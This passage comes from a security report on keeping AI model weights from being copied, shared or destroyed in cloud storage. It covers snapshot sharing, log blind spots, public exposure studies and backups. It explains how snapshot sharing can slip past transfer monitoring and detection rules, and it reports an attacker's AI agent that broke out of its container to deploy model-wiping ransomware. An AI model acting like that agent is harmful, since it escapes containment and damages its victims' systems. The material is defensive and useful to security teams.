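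A scanner that samples only 20 MB of a 1 TB file (0.002 per cent) can still find the header if it reads from the start of the file. Skipping whole containers is a much bigger problem, because an algorithm that selects containers likely to hold personal data may skip a bucket that holds only weights.

Finally, a search can run too late to find a copy. Microsoft says that Defender finds a new AWS bucket within 48 hours but may take eight days to notice changed files in a bucket it already knows. A test copy in an existing bucket could easily be created and deleted between scans.

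### How a scanner can add to the risk

Searching for copies can create more of them. When Defender examines a virtual machine's disk, it takes a temporary snapshot, which includes any weights on the disk. Defender deletes the snapshot afterwards, but other scanners may leave theirs behind if a scan crashes. For AWS databases, Microsoft describes a process that creates a snapshot in the customer's account and copies it to an isolated environment that Microsoft owns. Weights are rarely in databases, but a host should ask whether any scanner it uses moves disk snapshots out of its accounts.

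Scanners also have unusually broad permissions. The role that Defender uses for AWS buckets can read files and use the key service to decrypt them. Defender's database role can copy every database snapshot in the account. Google's scanner needs access to all the data it profiles, which may be a whole organisation's. A thief who took over such a role could skip most of the work of finding a weakly protected copy. Limiting a scanner to file headers is difficult because permission to read the first 16 bytes of a file normally includes permission to read the rest.

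A host can reduce these risks by running the scanner inside the host's own accounts, blocking the scanner's internet access and removing its permissions between searches. The host can also limit how much data the scanner reads. A search that reads 1 MB from each of 10,000 large files needs 10 GB, so a 20 GB limit would allow that search but stop anyone from using the scanner's login to copy a 1 TB model. The limit would be too low for searches that use full hashes or byte sequences, so staff should approve those individually. They should also give each temporary snapshot an inventory entry that expires within a day, and check afterwards that the snapshot is gone.

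For most hosts, a well-restricted scanner probably poses less risk than copies that nobody looks for. This is less clear for an outside vendor's scanner with permanent access to everything. A host could reasonably exclude its main weight storage from such a scanner, since it already knows what is there, and use the scanner only in accounts that should contain no weights.

### Estimating how many copies remain

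Investigators cannot prove that a search found every copy, but they can use its overlap with a second search, or with the host's own list, to estimate roughly how many copies both missed. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose one search finds 40 copies and a second finds 30. If 24 copies appear in both, staff know of 46 (40 + 30 − 24). Chapman's formula, a version of the method that suits small numbers, adds one to each figure and subtracts one at the end:

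estimated total = (41 × 31 ÷ 25) − 1 ≈ 50

About four copies therefore remain unfound. Even if every assumption holds, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.7, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 46 to 55 copies in total, or zero to nine unfound.

The method assumes that every copy has some chance of turning up in either search, and that finding a copy in one search does not change its chance of turning up in the other. Copies in places that neither search can reach violate the first assumption. If an unconnected account holds another 20 copies, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70. The formula can therefore estimate only how many copies staff overlooked in the places they searched.

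The second assumption often fails too. Two tools that rely on the same labels will miss the same unlabelled copies, so the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the searches cover different places. If one search finds 40 snapshots and the other finds 30 files in buckets, with no overlap, the formula gives an absurd total of 1,270. Both searches should cover the same accounts and types of storage but use different methods, such as file headers for one and key-use records for the other.

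Staff also need to match the two lists carefully. If they fail to match four of the 24 copies that appear on both lists, they will count 50 known copies and estimate a total of about 60. They should count each snapshot schedule once, however many snapshots it has made.

### Testing a search with planted files

A more direct test is to hide harmless files and count how many the search finds. Someone outside the search team creates files that resemble the developer's weights, for example with a realistic header and random numbers in place of the real ones. They put these files in a variety of places and keep a private list of the locations.

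The planted files should cover the situations in which real copies are likely to go missing. Some should have misleading names, and others should be split into pieces, quantized to four bits or encrypted with a customer-managed key. A few should be inside disk snapshots, container images and old file versions. At least some have to be full size, or the test will not show whether a scanner skips large files. Each file needs a unique mark so that staff can identify it afterwards, but the search team must not know the mark, or they could search for it.

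If the search finds 17 of 20 planted files, its detection rate is 85 per cent, but with so few files the true rate could be from about 62 to 97 per cent. A search that finds all 20 could still miss up to 14 per cent of such files. If 60 files are planted and the search finds them all, that upper limit falls to about 5 per cent.

The individual failures are often more useful than the overall detection rate. If all three missed files were under customer-managed keys, the host knows what to fix. The rate can also give a second estimate of the total number of copies. If a search finds 40 real copies and its detection rate is 85 per cent, there are probably about 47, provided that the planted files are about as hard to find as the real ones. That is difficult to arrange, because the person hiding the files can use only places they know about. Choosing accounts at random from the storage bill helps,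 because some may be accounts that the search team never connected.

When the test is over, the same person should delete all the planted files and check that no scheduled backup has copied them. Otherwise the next search will find snapshots of fake weights, and someone will have to work out that they are harmless.

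## Disk snapshots and machine images shared with outside accounts

A host can search only its own accounts, so it will not find a copy of the weights in someone else's. On the large clouds, an administrator can share a snapshot or machine image with another account by changing its permissions. Companies routinely do this to move backups and standard machine images between their own accounts. An intruder with an administrator's login can do it too, and a defence that looks for large outgoing transfers will probably miss it.

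### How sharing works on AWS

Each AWS snapshot has a list of other accounts that may use it, which is empty by default. According to AWS, an administrator shares a snapshot by adding the other account's 12-digit number. Users in that account can then copy the snapshot or create their own disk from it without changing the original. They get access to everything on the snapshot.

Machine images work much the same way, except that the recipient can start a virtual machine from the image. AWS used to require recipients to copy an encrypted image into their own account first, but it no longer does.

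The provider moves the data within its own network, so nothing large crosses the owner's internet connection, and the size of a 1 TB model is much less of an obstacle. *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that defenders who monitor transfers out of the cloud may not be watching transfers between accounts at the same provider. A thief who wants the weights on other computers still has to download them, but that download starts from the thief's account, which the host cannot monitor. The thief could also rent GPUs from the same provider and run the model there.

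The owner can stop sharing a snapshot with an account at any time, which prevents that account from making new copies of it. Any disk or snapshot the recipient has already made from it remains, because it belongs to the recipient's account, so sharing a snapshot for even ten minutes can give the recipient a lasting copy.

### What reaches the owner's log

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records some of these actions in the owner's account and others only in the recipient's.

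| Action | Where the record appears | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the owner's account creates, copies or shares a snapshot | Owner's management log | Yes |
| The outside account copies the shared snapshot | Owner's management log, as SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated | Yes |
| The outside account creates a disk from it | Owner's management log, as SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated | Yes |
| The outside account attaches that disk to a machine | Recipient's management log | Yes |
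| The outside account reads the shared snapshot's blocks directly | Recipient's data log | No |
| Someone in the owner's account reads a snapshot's blocks directly | Owner's data log | No |

Direct reads let a program fetch a snapshot's contents in blocks of 512 KiB without creating a disk. AWS introduced them for companies that make backup and recovery software. Owners could not log these reads until July 2021, when AWS added them to the data log (AWS, 2021). A full 1 TB disk has about 1.9 million blocks, and each block read is logged as a separate event, so a theft by this route would be obvious if the log had been turned on. The log costs extra, but an administrator can limit the cost by logging only certain operations, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains.

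AWS states that it does not send a snapshot's owner the events for reads made from another account, so turning on the data log does not help in that case. The owner might see only the permission change, even if the outsider had read the whole model. An investigator who finds that someone shared a snapshot of the weights should therefore not treat the absence of copy events as evidence that nobody took the weights.

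CloudTrail's built-in history covers only the last 90 days of management events, one region at a time. To keep records longer, an administrator has to set up a "trail", which saves them to a bucket and can cover every region.

The host usually owns any snapshot of the weights it hosts, so the developer receives these events only if the host agrees to pass them on.

### Detection rules and their false alarms

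Several security companies publish rules that search these logs for suspicious sharing. The broadest is Elastic's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public*, which runs every five minutes and raises an alert whenever someone successfully adds a permission to a snapshot. It should catch almost any sharing, but many of its alerts will be for harmless activity. Elastic's examples include approved copying between a company's own accounts and backup software that shares snapshots temporarily. The rule also raises an alert when someone adds the owner's own account, which changes nothing.

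Vendors give these alerts fairly low priority, presumably because so many are harmless. Elastic scores its current rule 47 out of 100 ("medium"), up from 21 ("low") for an earlier version, *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* (2024). Palo Alto Networks rates its alert, *A cloud snapshot of AWS database or storage was modified or shared*, only "informational". A busy security team may take days to look at such an alert, and by then the recipient could have copied the weights. A host should raise the priority of alerts about snapshots of any disk that has held weights.

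Other rules reduce false alarms by requiring a combination of events. Datadog's *AWS EBS Snapshot possible exfiltration* triggers when a snapshot is created and snapshot permissions are changed within 15 minutes. This fits an intruder who makes a new snapshot and shares it immediately. But a host with daily backups may already have 30 snapshots of the weights, and the rule can miss an intruder who shares one of those.

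Splunk's rule *AWS Exfiltration via EC2 Snapshot* covers four actions: creating a snapshot, viewing its permissions, changing them and deleting it. An alert requires the same user to take at least two of these actions within a five-minute period. The periods are fixed, so actions at 10:04 and 10:06 fall into different periods and do not count together. The rule can also trigger an alert when backup software creates one snapshot and deletes another without sharing either. It is off by default. Once enabled, it runs hourly on events that are 10 to 70 minutes old, so an alert can arrive more than an hour after the theft.

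Despite its name, Splunk's *ASL AWS EC2 Snapshot Shared Externally* rule matches only snapshots that someone has made public, so it would miss one shared with a single outside account. Splunk has a separate rule for that, *AWS EC2 Snapshot Shared Externally*, which uses a different log source. A team running only the first rule could easily think it detects both kinds of sharing.

Machine images need their own rules because AWS records changes to their permissions under a different event name. Elastic's rule *AWS EC2 AMI Shared with Another Account* avoids many false alarms by ignoring changes made by AWS's marketplace and by Packer and Ansible, two common automation tools. However, it identifies the two tools by their self-reported names, so it would also ignore an intruder who used one of them or copied its name.

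None of these rules comes with a list of trusted accounts, since only the customer knows which accounts it trusts. Elastic tells the analyst to check whether the recipient is approved. Comparing the recipient with a list is easy because the owner's log entry includes the recipient's account number, as Datadog's *Stealing an EBS snapshot by creating a snapshot and sharing it* shows. Keeping the list accurate is harder. If a former contractor's account stays on it, a rule that uses the list will ignore snapshots shared with that account. The list also doesn't help if an intruder has taken over a trusted account.

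Weights are easier to protect from improper sharing than ordinary data because few accounts have a legitimate reason to receive them. A host could keep a separate list of accounts approved to receive snapshots of weights, perhaps only two or three, and treat sharing with any other account as an emergency. The host can draw this list from the inventory.

### When a shared snapshot is unreadable

Whether the recipient can read a shared snapshot depends on its encryption.

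| Encryption of the snapshot | Can the owner share it? | Can the outside account read it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| AWS's default key | No | No |
| Customer-managed key that the outside account may not use | Yes | No |
| Customer-managed key that the outside account may use | Yes | Yes |

A customer cannot give an outside account permission to use AWS's default key, because AWS controls that key's policy, but can decide who has permission to use a customer-managed key. AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot* lists the permissions the recipient needs, including permission to decrypt data and to create "grants". A grant lets another party, such as an AWS service that needs the key to open a disk, use it for a limited purpose. AWS recommends allowing the recipient to create grants only through an AWS service.

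Nobody can share a snapshot encrypted with the default key, but an administrator can copy it under a different key and share the copy. AWS describes this procedure for database snapshots, using a customer-managed key that the other account is allowed to use. An intruder could do the same with a login that has permission to read the original and control the new key. The default key therefore prevents accidental sharing better than it stops an intruder with broad permissions.

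With a customer-managed key, the protection depends on what the stolen login can do. If it can manage snapshots but not keys, the intruder can share the snapshot but the recipient cannot read it. If it can also change the key's policy, encryption provides little protection. AWS offers an automated procedure that changes both the key's policy and the snapshot's permissions, so one login with enough permissions can do both. A host should assign snapshot management and key management to different people, so that an intruder needs two logins.

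When an outside account uses a customer-managed key, AWS records the use in both the key owner's account and the caller's. The owner may therefore see that the outside account decrypted something, even without a record of which blocks it read directly.

A recipient can also re-encrypt a copy with their own key. This is normal in legitimate backups, and AWS explains how to schedule copies to another account under a different key. Blocking a thief's use of the original key may make the copy unreadable, but only if it happens before the thief re-encrypts it. Anyone responding to a suspected theft should therefore withdraw access to the key at the same time as the sharing permission.

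### What differs on Azure and Google Cloud

On Azure, an administrator can create a temporary link, called a shared access signature, for downloading a snapshot. Anyone with the link can use it until it expires, even without an Azure account. cyberbuff's *T1537*, a copy of an older version of the MITRE entry, says creating such a link leaves a "Get Snapshot SAS URL" event in Azure's Activity Log.

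That event shows who created the link but not who will receive it, so a list of trusted accounts is much less useful. A host needs a list of the people and programs that may create links, and an alert whenever anyone else does. The download comes from Azure's storage, so a firewall around the host's machines would not block it. Each Azure disk and snapshot also has a setting that prevents downloads from the public internet.

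On Google Cloud, an administrator shares a snapshot or image by giving an outside user, group or program a role that allows them to use it. The administrator can assign this role for one snapshot or for a whole project, which is roughly equivalent to an AWS account. A project-level role can also cover snapshots created later, so the host must check the project's permissions as well as those of each snapshot.

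Google's management log always records permission changes, but logging most reads is optional, as on AWS. An organisation can use one policy to limit which projects may use its disks, images and snapshots, and another to stop administrators from giving roles to people outside approved organisations.

### Thefts that used snapshots

The best-documented case is the theft of data from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) in September 2016. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into cloud machines that the DNC used to test its analytics software. According to a US indictment quoted by the national security and law blog emptywheel (2018), they made snapshots using "the cloud provider's own technology". They moved the snapshots to an account they controlled and from there to their own computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's report on Russian interference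 in the 2016 election. They took about 300 GB, enough to hold a model with 600 billion parameters at four bits each.

The security company CrowdStrike discovered the intrusion on 20 September through a monitoring service it had set up after a breach that spring (Democratic National Committee, 2018). The committee's complaint, quoted in emptywheel's *Information in Amended DNC Lawsuit*, dates the stolen snapshots to between 5 and 22 September. If that is right, the GRU had been taking snapshots for 15 days before anyone noticed, and it took at least one more after the discovery. The Department of Justice says the GRU began on 20 September, which would make the detection almost immediate. Neither account explains whether the GRU moved the snapshots by changing their sharing permissions or in some other way.

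A theft from Imperva, an American security company, took much longer to discover. In 2017 Imperva created a snapshot of a customer database for testing. It also left an internal machine with an AWS access key on it accessible from the internet. An intruder broke into the machine, took the key and used it to reach the snapshot in October 2018. *Security Incident Update*, by Anand, then Imperva's chief technology officer, reports that the company learned of the theft on 20 August 2019, when an outsider sent it some of the data and asked for a reward.

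The snapshot was 13 months old when the intruder took it, and Imperva found out ten months later. By then, Imperva had been collecting CloudTrail records for about two years. Nobody had acted on the records at the time of the theft, but they later helped Imperva's investigators date it. If Imperva had relied on CloudTrail's 90-day history, the records of the theft would have been gone by the time it investigated.

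More recently, the security company Rapid7 investigated two intrusions in September 2025 by an extortion group. According to Rapid7's *Crimson Collective* (2025), the group got in with leaked access keys and, where it could, created new users with full administrator rights. It then took snapshots of the victim's databases and disks, and made the disk snapshots readable from new virtual machines it had started in the victim's own account. When it succeeded in taking data, it sent the victim an extortion note. Rapid7 reconstructed the intrusion steps from CloudTrail records but does not say what first alerted the victims.

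Because the new machines were inside the victim's account, the group did not need to share the disk snapshots with anyone. Alerts for permission changes alone would have missed this. A host also needs alerts for new snapshots of disks that hold weights and for new disks made from those snapshots. In this kind of theft, the data still has to leave the victim's account by another route, so limits on outbound traffic could help.

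AWS's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* also lists creating snapshots as a way to steal data. It is part of a catalogue that AWS bases on incidents its response team has investigated. The catalogue gives no case counts, so it does not show how common the method is. Of the three named cases, only the DNC's clearly involved moving snapshots to an outside account, and none involved model weights. The cases are still good evidence that intruders look for snapshots and know how to use them. In two of the three, the stolen data came from a test system or a test copy.

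### Settings to apply, and how to check them

The steps below are for AWS. They start with settings that prevent sharing, because an alert may arrive only after the recipient has a copy. The checks should use an empty test snapshot and a separate test account, not real weights.

1. **Restrict who can share.** Allow only one or two administrator roles to change the permissions of snapshots and images. A service control policy, which limits what users in an organisation's accounts can do, can enforce this everywhere. AWS recommends testing such policies in a development environment first. To check the restriction, log in as an ordinary engineer and try to share the test snapshot. AWS should refuse.

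2. **Keep outsiders off the key.** Encrypt every snapshot of the weights with a customer-managed key, and make sure that nobody who can share snapshots can also change the key's policy. Read the policy and look up every account number in it. Then share an encrypted test snapshot with the test account but withhold the key. The test account should be unable to create a usable disk.

3. **Block public sharing in every region.** This setting does not prevent sharing with a named account, so it cannot replace step 1. Try to make an unencrypted test snapshot public in each region, since AWS never allows public sharing of encrypted ones. Use a role that normally has permission to share. The log should show the error "Client.OperationNotPermitted".

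4. **Remove old permissions.** The first three steps may leave existing permissions in place. List the accounts that can use each snapshot and image, in every region, and remove any that are not approved. Someone other than the person who removed them should then produce the list again. If an unapproved account had access to the weights, investigate whether it made a copy.

5. **Keep the right logs.** Set up a trail that covers all regions, and store its records in an account that the administrators of the snapshots cannot change. Turn on the data log for direct reads wherever snapshots of the weights exist. To test it, read one block of a test snapshot and look for the event. Also confirm that the team can still retrieve a record more than 90 days old.

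6. **Set up alerts.** Raise an urgent alert when someone shares a snapshot or image of the weights with an account that is not on the short list, or creates one outside the normal schedule. Share a test snapshot labelled as weights with the test account, and measure how long it takes until a person responds. Datadog's open-source tool Stratus Red Team can run a similar test automatically.

7. **Automate the first response.** AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS* explains that events affecting snapshots can trigger a program. A host could use CloudTrail's record of a permission change in the same way, to remove an unapproved account within moments. Repeat the test from step 6 and check that the permission disappears. Then try to copy the snapshot from the test account before the program removes the permission. If the copy succeeds, a thief's might too, so staff still need to investigate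 every alert.

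## Snapshots and storage left open to the public

An AWS administrator who can share a snapshot with one outside account can usually share it with everyone. Once a snapshot is public, anyone with an AWS account can copy it or create a disk from it. A short command lists all the public snapshots in a region, so people can find them without having a particular company in mind. Researchers have used such lists to find passwords, source code and customer records. Reports of private AI models found this way are much rarer.

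### How a copy becomes public

People often make a copy public for convenience. According to the security company Duo, some users make database snapshots public because they think "public" means everyone in their own organisation, and some developers do it because it is quicker than listing the accounts that need access. Ofer Maor of Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud intrusions, told VentureBeat that someone may make a snapshot public for a few minutes to pass it to a colleague, then forget about it.

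The owner may not notice that a copy is public because backups continue as before and the bill stays the same. Security Café's *AWS CloudQuarry* (2024) explains that a list of public snapshots will not reveal a public machine image, because making the image public does not make its underlying snapshot public. AWS also marks images as deprecated two years after their creation, which hides public images from the web console, but anyone can still find and use them from the command line.

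The storage buckets where trained weights are usually first stored can also be public. Datadog counted close to 20 publicly reported breaches from public AWS buckets in 2022.

### Disk and database snapshots

Public snapshots are easy to count, but finding out whether they contain anything sensitive requires opening them. Scott Piper, a consultant working for Duo, found 116,386 public disk snapshots from 3,213 AWS accounts. Many may have been public on purpose.

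Ben Morris of the security company Bishop Fox looked inside public AWS disk snapshots in 2019. His tool searched AWS's list of them, copied them, attached the copies to a machine and listed the files. According to TechCrunch (2019), this took two months and cost a few hundred dollars in cloud services. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Morris confirmed 50 exposures by hand in one region and estimated about 750 to 1,250 across all regions. He found administrators' passwords, source code and settings for private networks. One snapshot came from a contractor that stores data for US federal agencies.

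Morris's estimate is about 1 per cent of Piper's count. They did not count the same snapshots, so this is only a rough guide to what share of public snapshots are harmful.

Morris said his tool would copy a disk that was public for even a couple of minutes. He also said, in a statement from Bishop Fox (2019), that owners had no way to know about the copying. Owners can now see such copies in AWS's log, but they can't see direct reads there.

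Mitiga studied public database snapshots from 21 September to 20 October 2022. Its tool searched all AWS regions every hour and cloned the snapshots it found into Mitiga's own account to examine them. Dark Reading's *Thousands of Amazon RDS Snapshots Are Leaking Corporate PII* reports that Mitiga saw 2,783 snapshots. Of these, 810 were public for the whole month and 1,859 for one or two days. One exposed a car rental agency's customer records for the whole month. Another, public for about four hours, held private messages and password hashes from a dating app with around 2,200 users. Mitiga could often identify the owner from the snapshot's name or the database's main username. The press accounts don't give a total for snapshots with sensitive data.

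At the time, AWS did not log copies of public database snapshots. It emailed owners to check that they had meant to make a snapshot public, but in Mitiga's test the email took 23 minutes to arrive. If the owner withdrew the snapshot as soon as the email arrived, a thief who scanned once an hour would have about a 38 per cent chance of seeing it, and one who scanned every few minutes would almost certainly see it.

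Few public snapshots may be sensitive, but even one can be a serious leak. *Publicly Exposed AWS Document DB Snapshots* (ramimac.me, 2024) describes a smaller search, made in May 2024 across 28 regions, that found 634 public snapshots of database clusters, 52 of them from Amazon's DocumentDB service. Of those 52, 30 had names that suggested tests or examples, and only one of the other 22 contained any data. It held 8.4 million user records, apparently from the Brazilian business of the cinema chain Cinemark. At about 3.5 TB, it was large enough to hold three 1 TB models, so size alone does not prevent a snapshot from being made public by mistake.

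### Machine images and container registries

Studies of images mostly look for passwords and keys. Their main figures vary greatly, partly because some studies count everything that looks like a secret and others count only secrets that work.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) examined 337,171 container images and, after excluding known test secrets, found secrets in 28,621 of them (8.5 per cent). Most of the images came from Docker Hub, the largest public registry. The researchers chose repositories there using search terms and took one image from each. The other images came from private registries that anyone on the internet could reach, which the researchers found by scanning all IPv4 internet addresses for machines that answered on the usual registry port. They found 8,076 such registries on 1 August 2022 and 5,656 five days later, so a single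 scan can miss registries that are open only some of the time.

In December 2023, Eduard Agavriloae and Matei Josephs of Security Café listed about 3.1 million public AWS machine images in 27 regions. They excluded images from AWS and its marketplace, images they could not open, and images from any account with more than 50 left on the list, which left 27,858. They found 121 different working AWS keys, including about 20 with full control of an account. The true number may be higher, because they excluded the accounts with the most images on the assumption that these were probably vendors that had published them intentionally.

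Warnings to the owners had little effect. The researchers emailed more than 70 companies and got about five replies. Ninety days later, all but ten of the keys still worked. AWS then notified its customers, but 58 keys were still valid two weeks after that.

In *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, Morag (2025) describes a more recent scan of Docker Hub, in which the security company Flare examined images uploaded in November 2025. Flare found 10,456 images with at least one exposed key. The most serious cases came from 205 publishers' accounts, 101 of which Flare could link to companies. Some company secrets were in the personal accounts of employees or contractors, which the company's own security tools would not scan. For example, a bank's chief software architect had an account with more than 430 public images associated with the bank.

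Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, scanned more than 90,000 Docker Hub publishers and tested the results more strictly. Their scanner flagged 98,816 possible secrets in known formats, but they could confirm only 199 as working, about 0.2 per cent. This is a minimum, because they had automatic tests for only some types of secret and some keys may have expired before they were tested. But the scanner's output was also noisy, with more than 50,000 of the candidates coming from seven files.

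Of the 199 working credentials, 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. A key for OpenAI or Anthropic lets a thief run models at someone else's expense but not download the weights. A Hugging Face token may be more dangerous, since it could let the thief download a company's private models.

Pagani and Ivanov also recovered files that developers thought they had deleted. A container image consists of layers, each recording the changes from one step of the build. If an engineer adds weights in one layer and deletes them in the next, the finished program cannot access them, but anyone who downloads the image can extract them from the earlier layer.

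The table separates what each study examined from what it found inside.

| Study | What was public | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 2019 | Disk snapshots in one AWS region | 50 confirmed exposures |
| Mitiga, 2022 | 2,783 database snapshots in a month | Several sensitive databases; no total reported |
| Dahlmanns and colleagues, 2023 | 337,171 container images | 28,621 images with secrets |
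| Security Café, 2024 | 3.1 million machine images, cut to 27,858 | 121 working AWS keys |
| ramimac.me, 2024 | 52 DocumentDB snapshots | One with sensitive data |
| Morag, 2025 | One month of Docker Hub uploads | 10,456 images with keys |
| Pagani and Ivanov, 2026 | Images from over 90,000 Docker Hub publishers | 98,816 possible secrets, 199 confirmed |

These figures do not show whether exposure is rising or falling, because the studies used different sampling methods and different definitions of a secret.

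### Microsoft's 38 TB storage link

In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 TB of private data while sharing open image-recognition models. The researchers had posted a link to the models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that let anyone use the link without logging in. It should have covered only the models, but it opened the entire storage account and let visitors change or delete files as well as read them.

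Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* says the account held backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) says both employees had left the company, and that the link exposed no customer data. These secondary copies had probably been of little use for some time.

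The link was public for almost three years:

- On 20 July 2020, Microsoft's researchers posted it on GitHub with an expiry date of 5 October 2021.
- On 6 October 2021, the day after it expired, they extended it to 2051.
- On 22 June 2023, Wiz found the link and reported it.
- On 24 June 2023, Microsoft cancelled it.

Microsoft's own scanner had detected this link in the GitHub repository, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the result as a false positive.

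The storage account's settings still showed it as private, so an administrator who checked only those settings would have seen nothing wrong. Unlike creating a download link for a disk snapshot, creating this type of link leaves no record in Azure, because the user's browser signs the link with the account's key. Azure therefore has no list of existing links.

Azure can record the use of a storage link, but someone has to turn on detailed logging for each storage account and pay for it. By default, Azure keeps general usage figures for up to 93 days. If Microsoft had only those figures, it could have checked only about the last three months of the 35-month exposure. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz says whether detailed logging was on or whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

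The same mistake could easily expose model weights. If a research team publishes a small open model from the storage account where it keeps its private ones, a single overly broad link could expose those too. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders, which would have prevented most of the damage in this incident.

### Private models in public places

Documented cases of private model files in public storage are few, and none of the studies above reports finding frontier weights. The closest evidence is TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, which found 8,817 supposedly private container registries that anyone could open without a password. TrendAI examined 3,579 of them and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models. Some of the models, including ones for face recognition and traffic inspection, belonged to companies that sell surveillance systems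 to cities.

TrendAI does not say how many of the 1,453 models were proprietary. Some may have been copies of open models, whose exposure would do little harm. Based on their settings, 6,259 of the 8,817 registries also appeared to let outsiders upload files, which would have let an attacker replace a model with an altered one.

The lack of frontier cases is only weak evidence that frontier weights are never exposed this way. Most of the studies searched for text such as keys and passwords, and their tools would probably have ignored a weights file. A thief who wanted weights could, for instance, look for unusually large public disks. Still, few people handle frontier weights, and AWS does not let anyone make an encrypted snapshot public.

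### What the newer defaults leave open

Making an AWS machine image public by accident is now difficult. According to Security Café, the owner has to turn off an account-wide block, wait ten minutes and type "confirm" below a warning. The public images Security Café found may therefore come from people who meant to publish them but did not realise what was inside.

AWS offers a similar block for disk snapshots, but Datadog's *Publicly shared EBS snapshot* notes that customers must turn it on in every region they use. A host with 50 accounts, each using 28 regions, would have 1,400 settings, so it should apply them with a script. The block still allows sharing with chosen accounts. Mitiga recommended encrypting database snapshots, which prevents public sharing, and setting an organisation-wide policy that denies public sharing.

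None of these blocks applies to a registry that a team runs on its own machine, an employee's personal Docker Hub account, or an Azure storage link. After the 2023 exposure, Microsoft extended GitHub's automatic scanning to flag Azure storage links with excessive permissions or lifetimes. The scanning covers public code, but not links sent by email or chat.

Microsoft recommends that storage links expire within an hour. That limits how long a leaked link works, but an hour can be enough to download a whole model. For weights, it is more important to restrict which files the link can open and which network addresses can use it.

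### Checking an organisation for exposure

A good test is to look for the organisation's data from outside, as the researchers did:

- From an unrelated AWS account, list the public snapshots and machine images that belong to each of the organisation's account numbers. Repeat this in every region, include deprecated images, and check database snapshots separately.
- Search the management log for snapshots that someone made public and later made private again. AWS's Trusted Advisor and Config tools can find snapshots that are public now, but the log is needed for past exposures.
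- From a machine outside the company network, try to list the contents of every container registry without logging in.
- Search Docker Hub and GitHub for the organisation's name, its web domains, and the public accounts of its staff and contractors.
- Search code and documents for Azure storage links, and review any that a scanner found but someone dismissed. To cancel a link of the type Microsoft's researchers used, an administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

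If any of these checks finds weights, the organisation should assume that someone has copied them, even if they were public for only a few minutes.

The organisation should also make it easy for outsiders to report a problem. Of the more than 120 working AWS keys that Security Café found, only about five led to an account with a valid contact email. Cinemark fixed its problem within hours of the DocumentDB study's publication, but the researcher had spent a week trying to reach the company by email and social media.

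## Backups and disaster-recovery replicas

Deleting every spare copy of a model's weights would give a thief fewer places to look, but a single mistake or attack could then destroy the model. Training a frontier model is too expensive to repeat, so the developer needs at least one backup. A host may not need one, because it can usually download the model again. Both have to plan for attackers who want to destroy the weights.

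### Ransomware built to destroy models

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Clark (2026), threat research director at the cloud security company Sysdig, describes ENCFORGE, ransomware made for AI systems, in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for an attacker that uses an AI agent to carry out its intrusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* describes the attacker's earlier campaign as the first that a language model ran from start to finish.

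In July 2026, JADEPUFFER returned to a server it had attacked before. It got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. The flaw lets anyone run code on the server without logging in. The agent looked for cloud keys and passwords, then tried to download ENCFORGE. When the download failed, it wrote six scripts in under six minutes to break out of its container and run the program on the underlying machine.

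ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file extensions, including .safetensors, .gguf and .pt. It encrypts only parts of each file to save time, so a large model is not much safer than a small one. The program cannot send files anywhere, and Clark found no evidence of data theft. The case is good evidence that someone wants to hold models to ransom, but Clark does not report that the program encrypted anyone's model. Sysdig mentions planting text for the agent to find during the first campaign, which suggests that the server was a decoy.

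Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and warns that backups often cannot restore the current version because they may be weeks out of date. This is a problem for a model still in training, but a finished model doesn't change, so any backup made since its release is still current. Clark recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots of models in use.

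NIST's advice is more general. Its December 2025 draft cybersecurity profile for AI follows the structure of its Cybersecurity Framework, which recommends that organisations create, protect, maintain and test backups. The framework does not specify how many copies to keep, so one well-protected backup could satisfy it.

### Backups, replicas and archives

Backups, replicas and archives serve different purposes, though people often use the terms loosely. A backup preserves data as it was at one moment, so that staff can restore it later. A replica is updated as the original changes, so that a service can continue if a site fails. An archive holds data that nobody uses day to day, such as a retired model, often on cheap storage that takes hours to read.

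A replica is poor protection against ransomware. If an attacker encrypts or deletes the original weights, the replication software may make the same change at the second site within minutes. A host that relies on replicas alone could therefore lose every copy at once. Weights stolen from a backup or replica are as useful to a thief as the original.

An immutable backup is one that nobody can alter or delete for a set period. AWS offers this for files in buckets through Object Lock, which has two modes. In "governance" mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock. In "compliance" mode, even the account's most powerful user cannot delete a locked file early, except by closing the account. An attacker with an administrator's login could encrypt a model's working copies but could not alter or delete a copy locked this way.

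The lock on an immutable backup does not stop anyone from reading the file, so a thief can copy it as easily as an ordinary backup. It also does not stop anyone from deleting the encryption key, which would make the backup useless. AWS makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, so staff can cancel a malicious request if they notice it in time. A long lock also delays deletion of the backup when the developer retires the model. A 30-day lock that staff renew each month avoids most of that delay.

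### How a thief copied LastPass's backups

In 2022 a thief copied backups of the encrypted "vaults" in which LastPass, a password manager, stores its customers' passwords. The fullest account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

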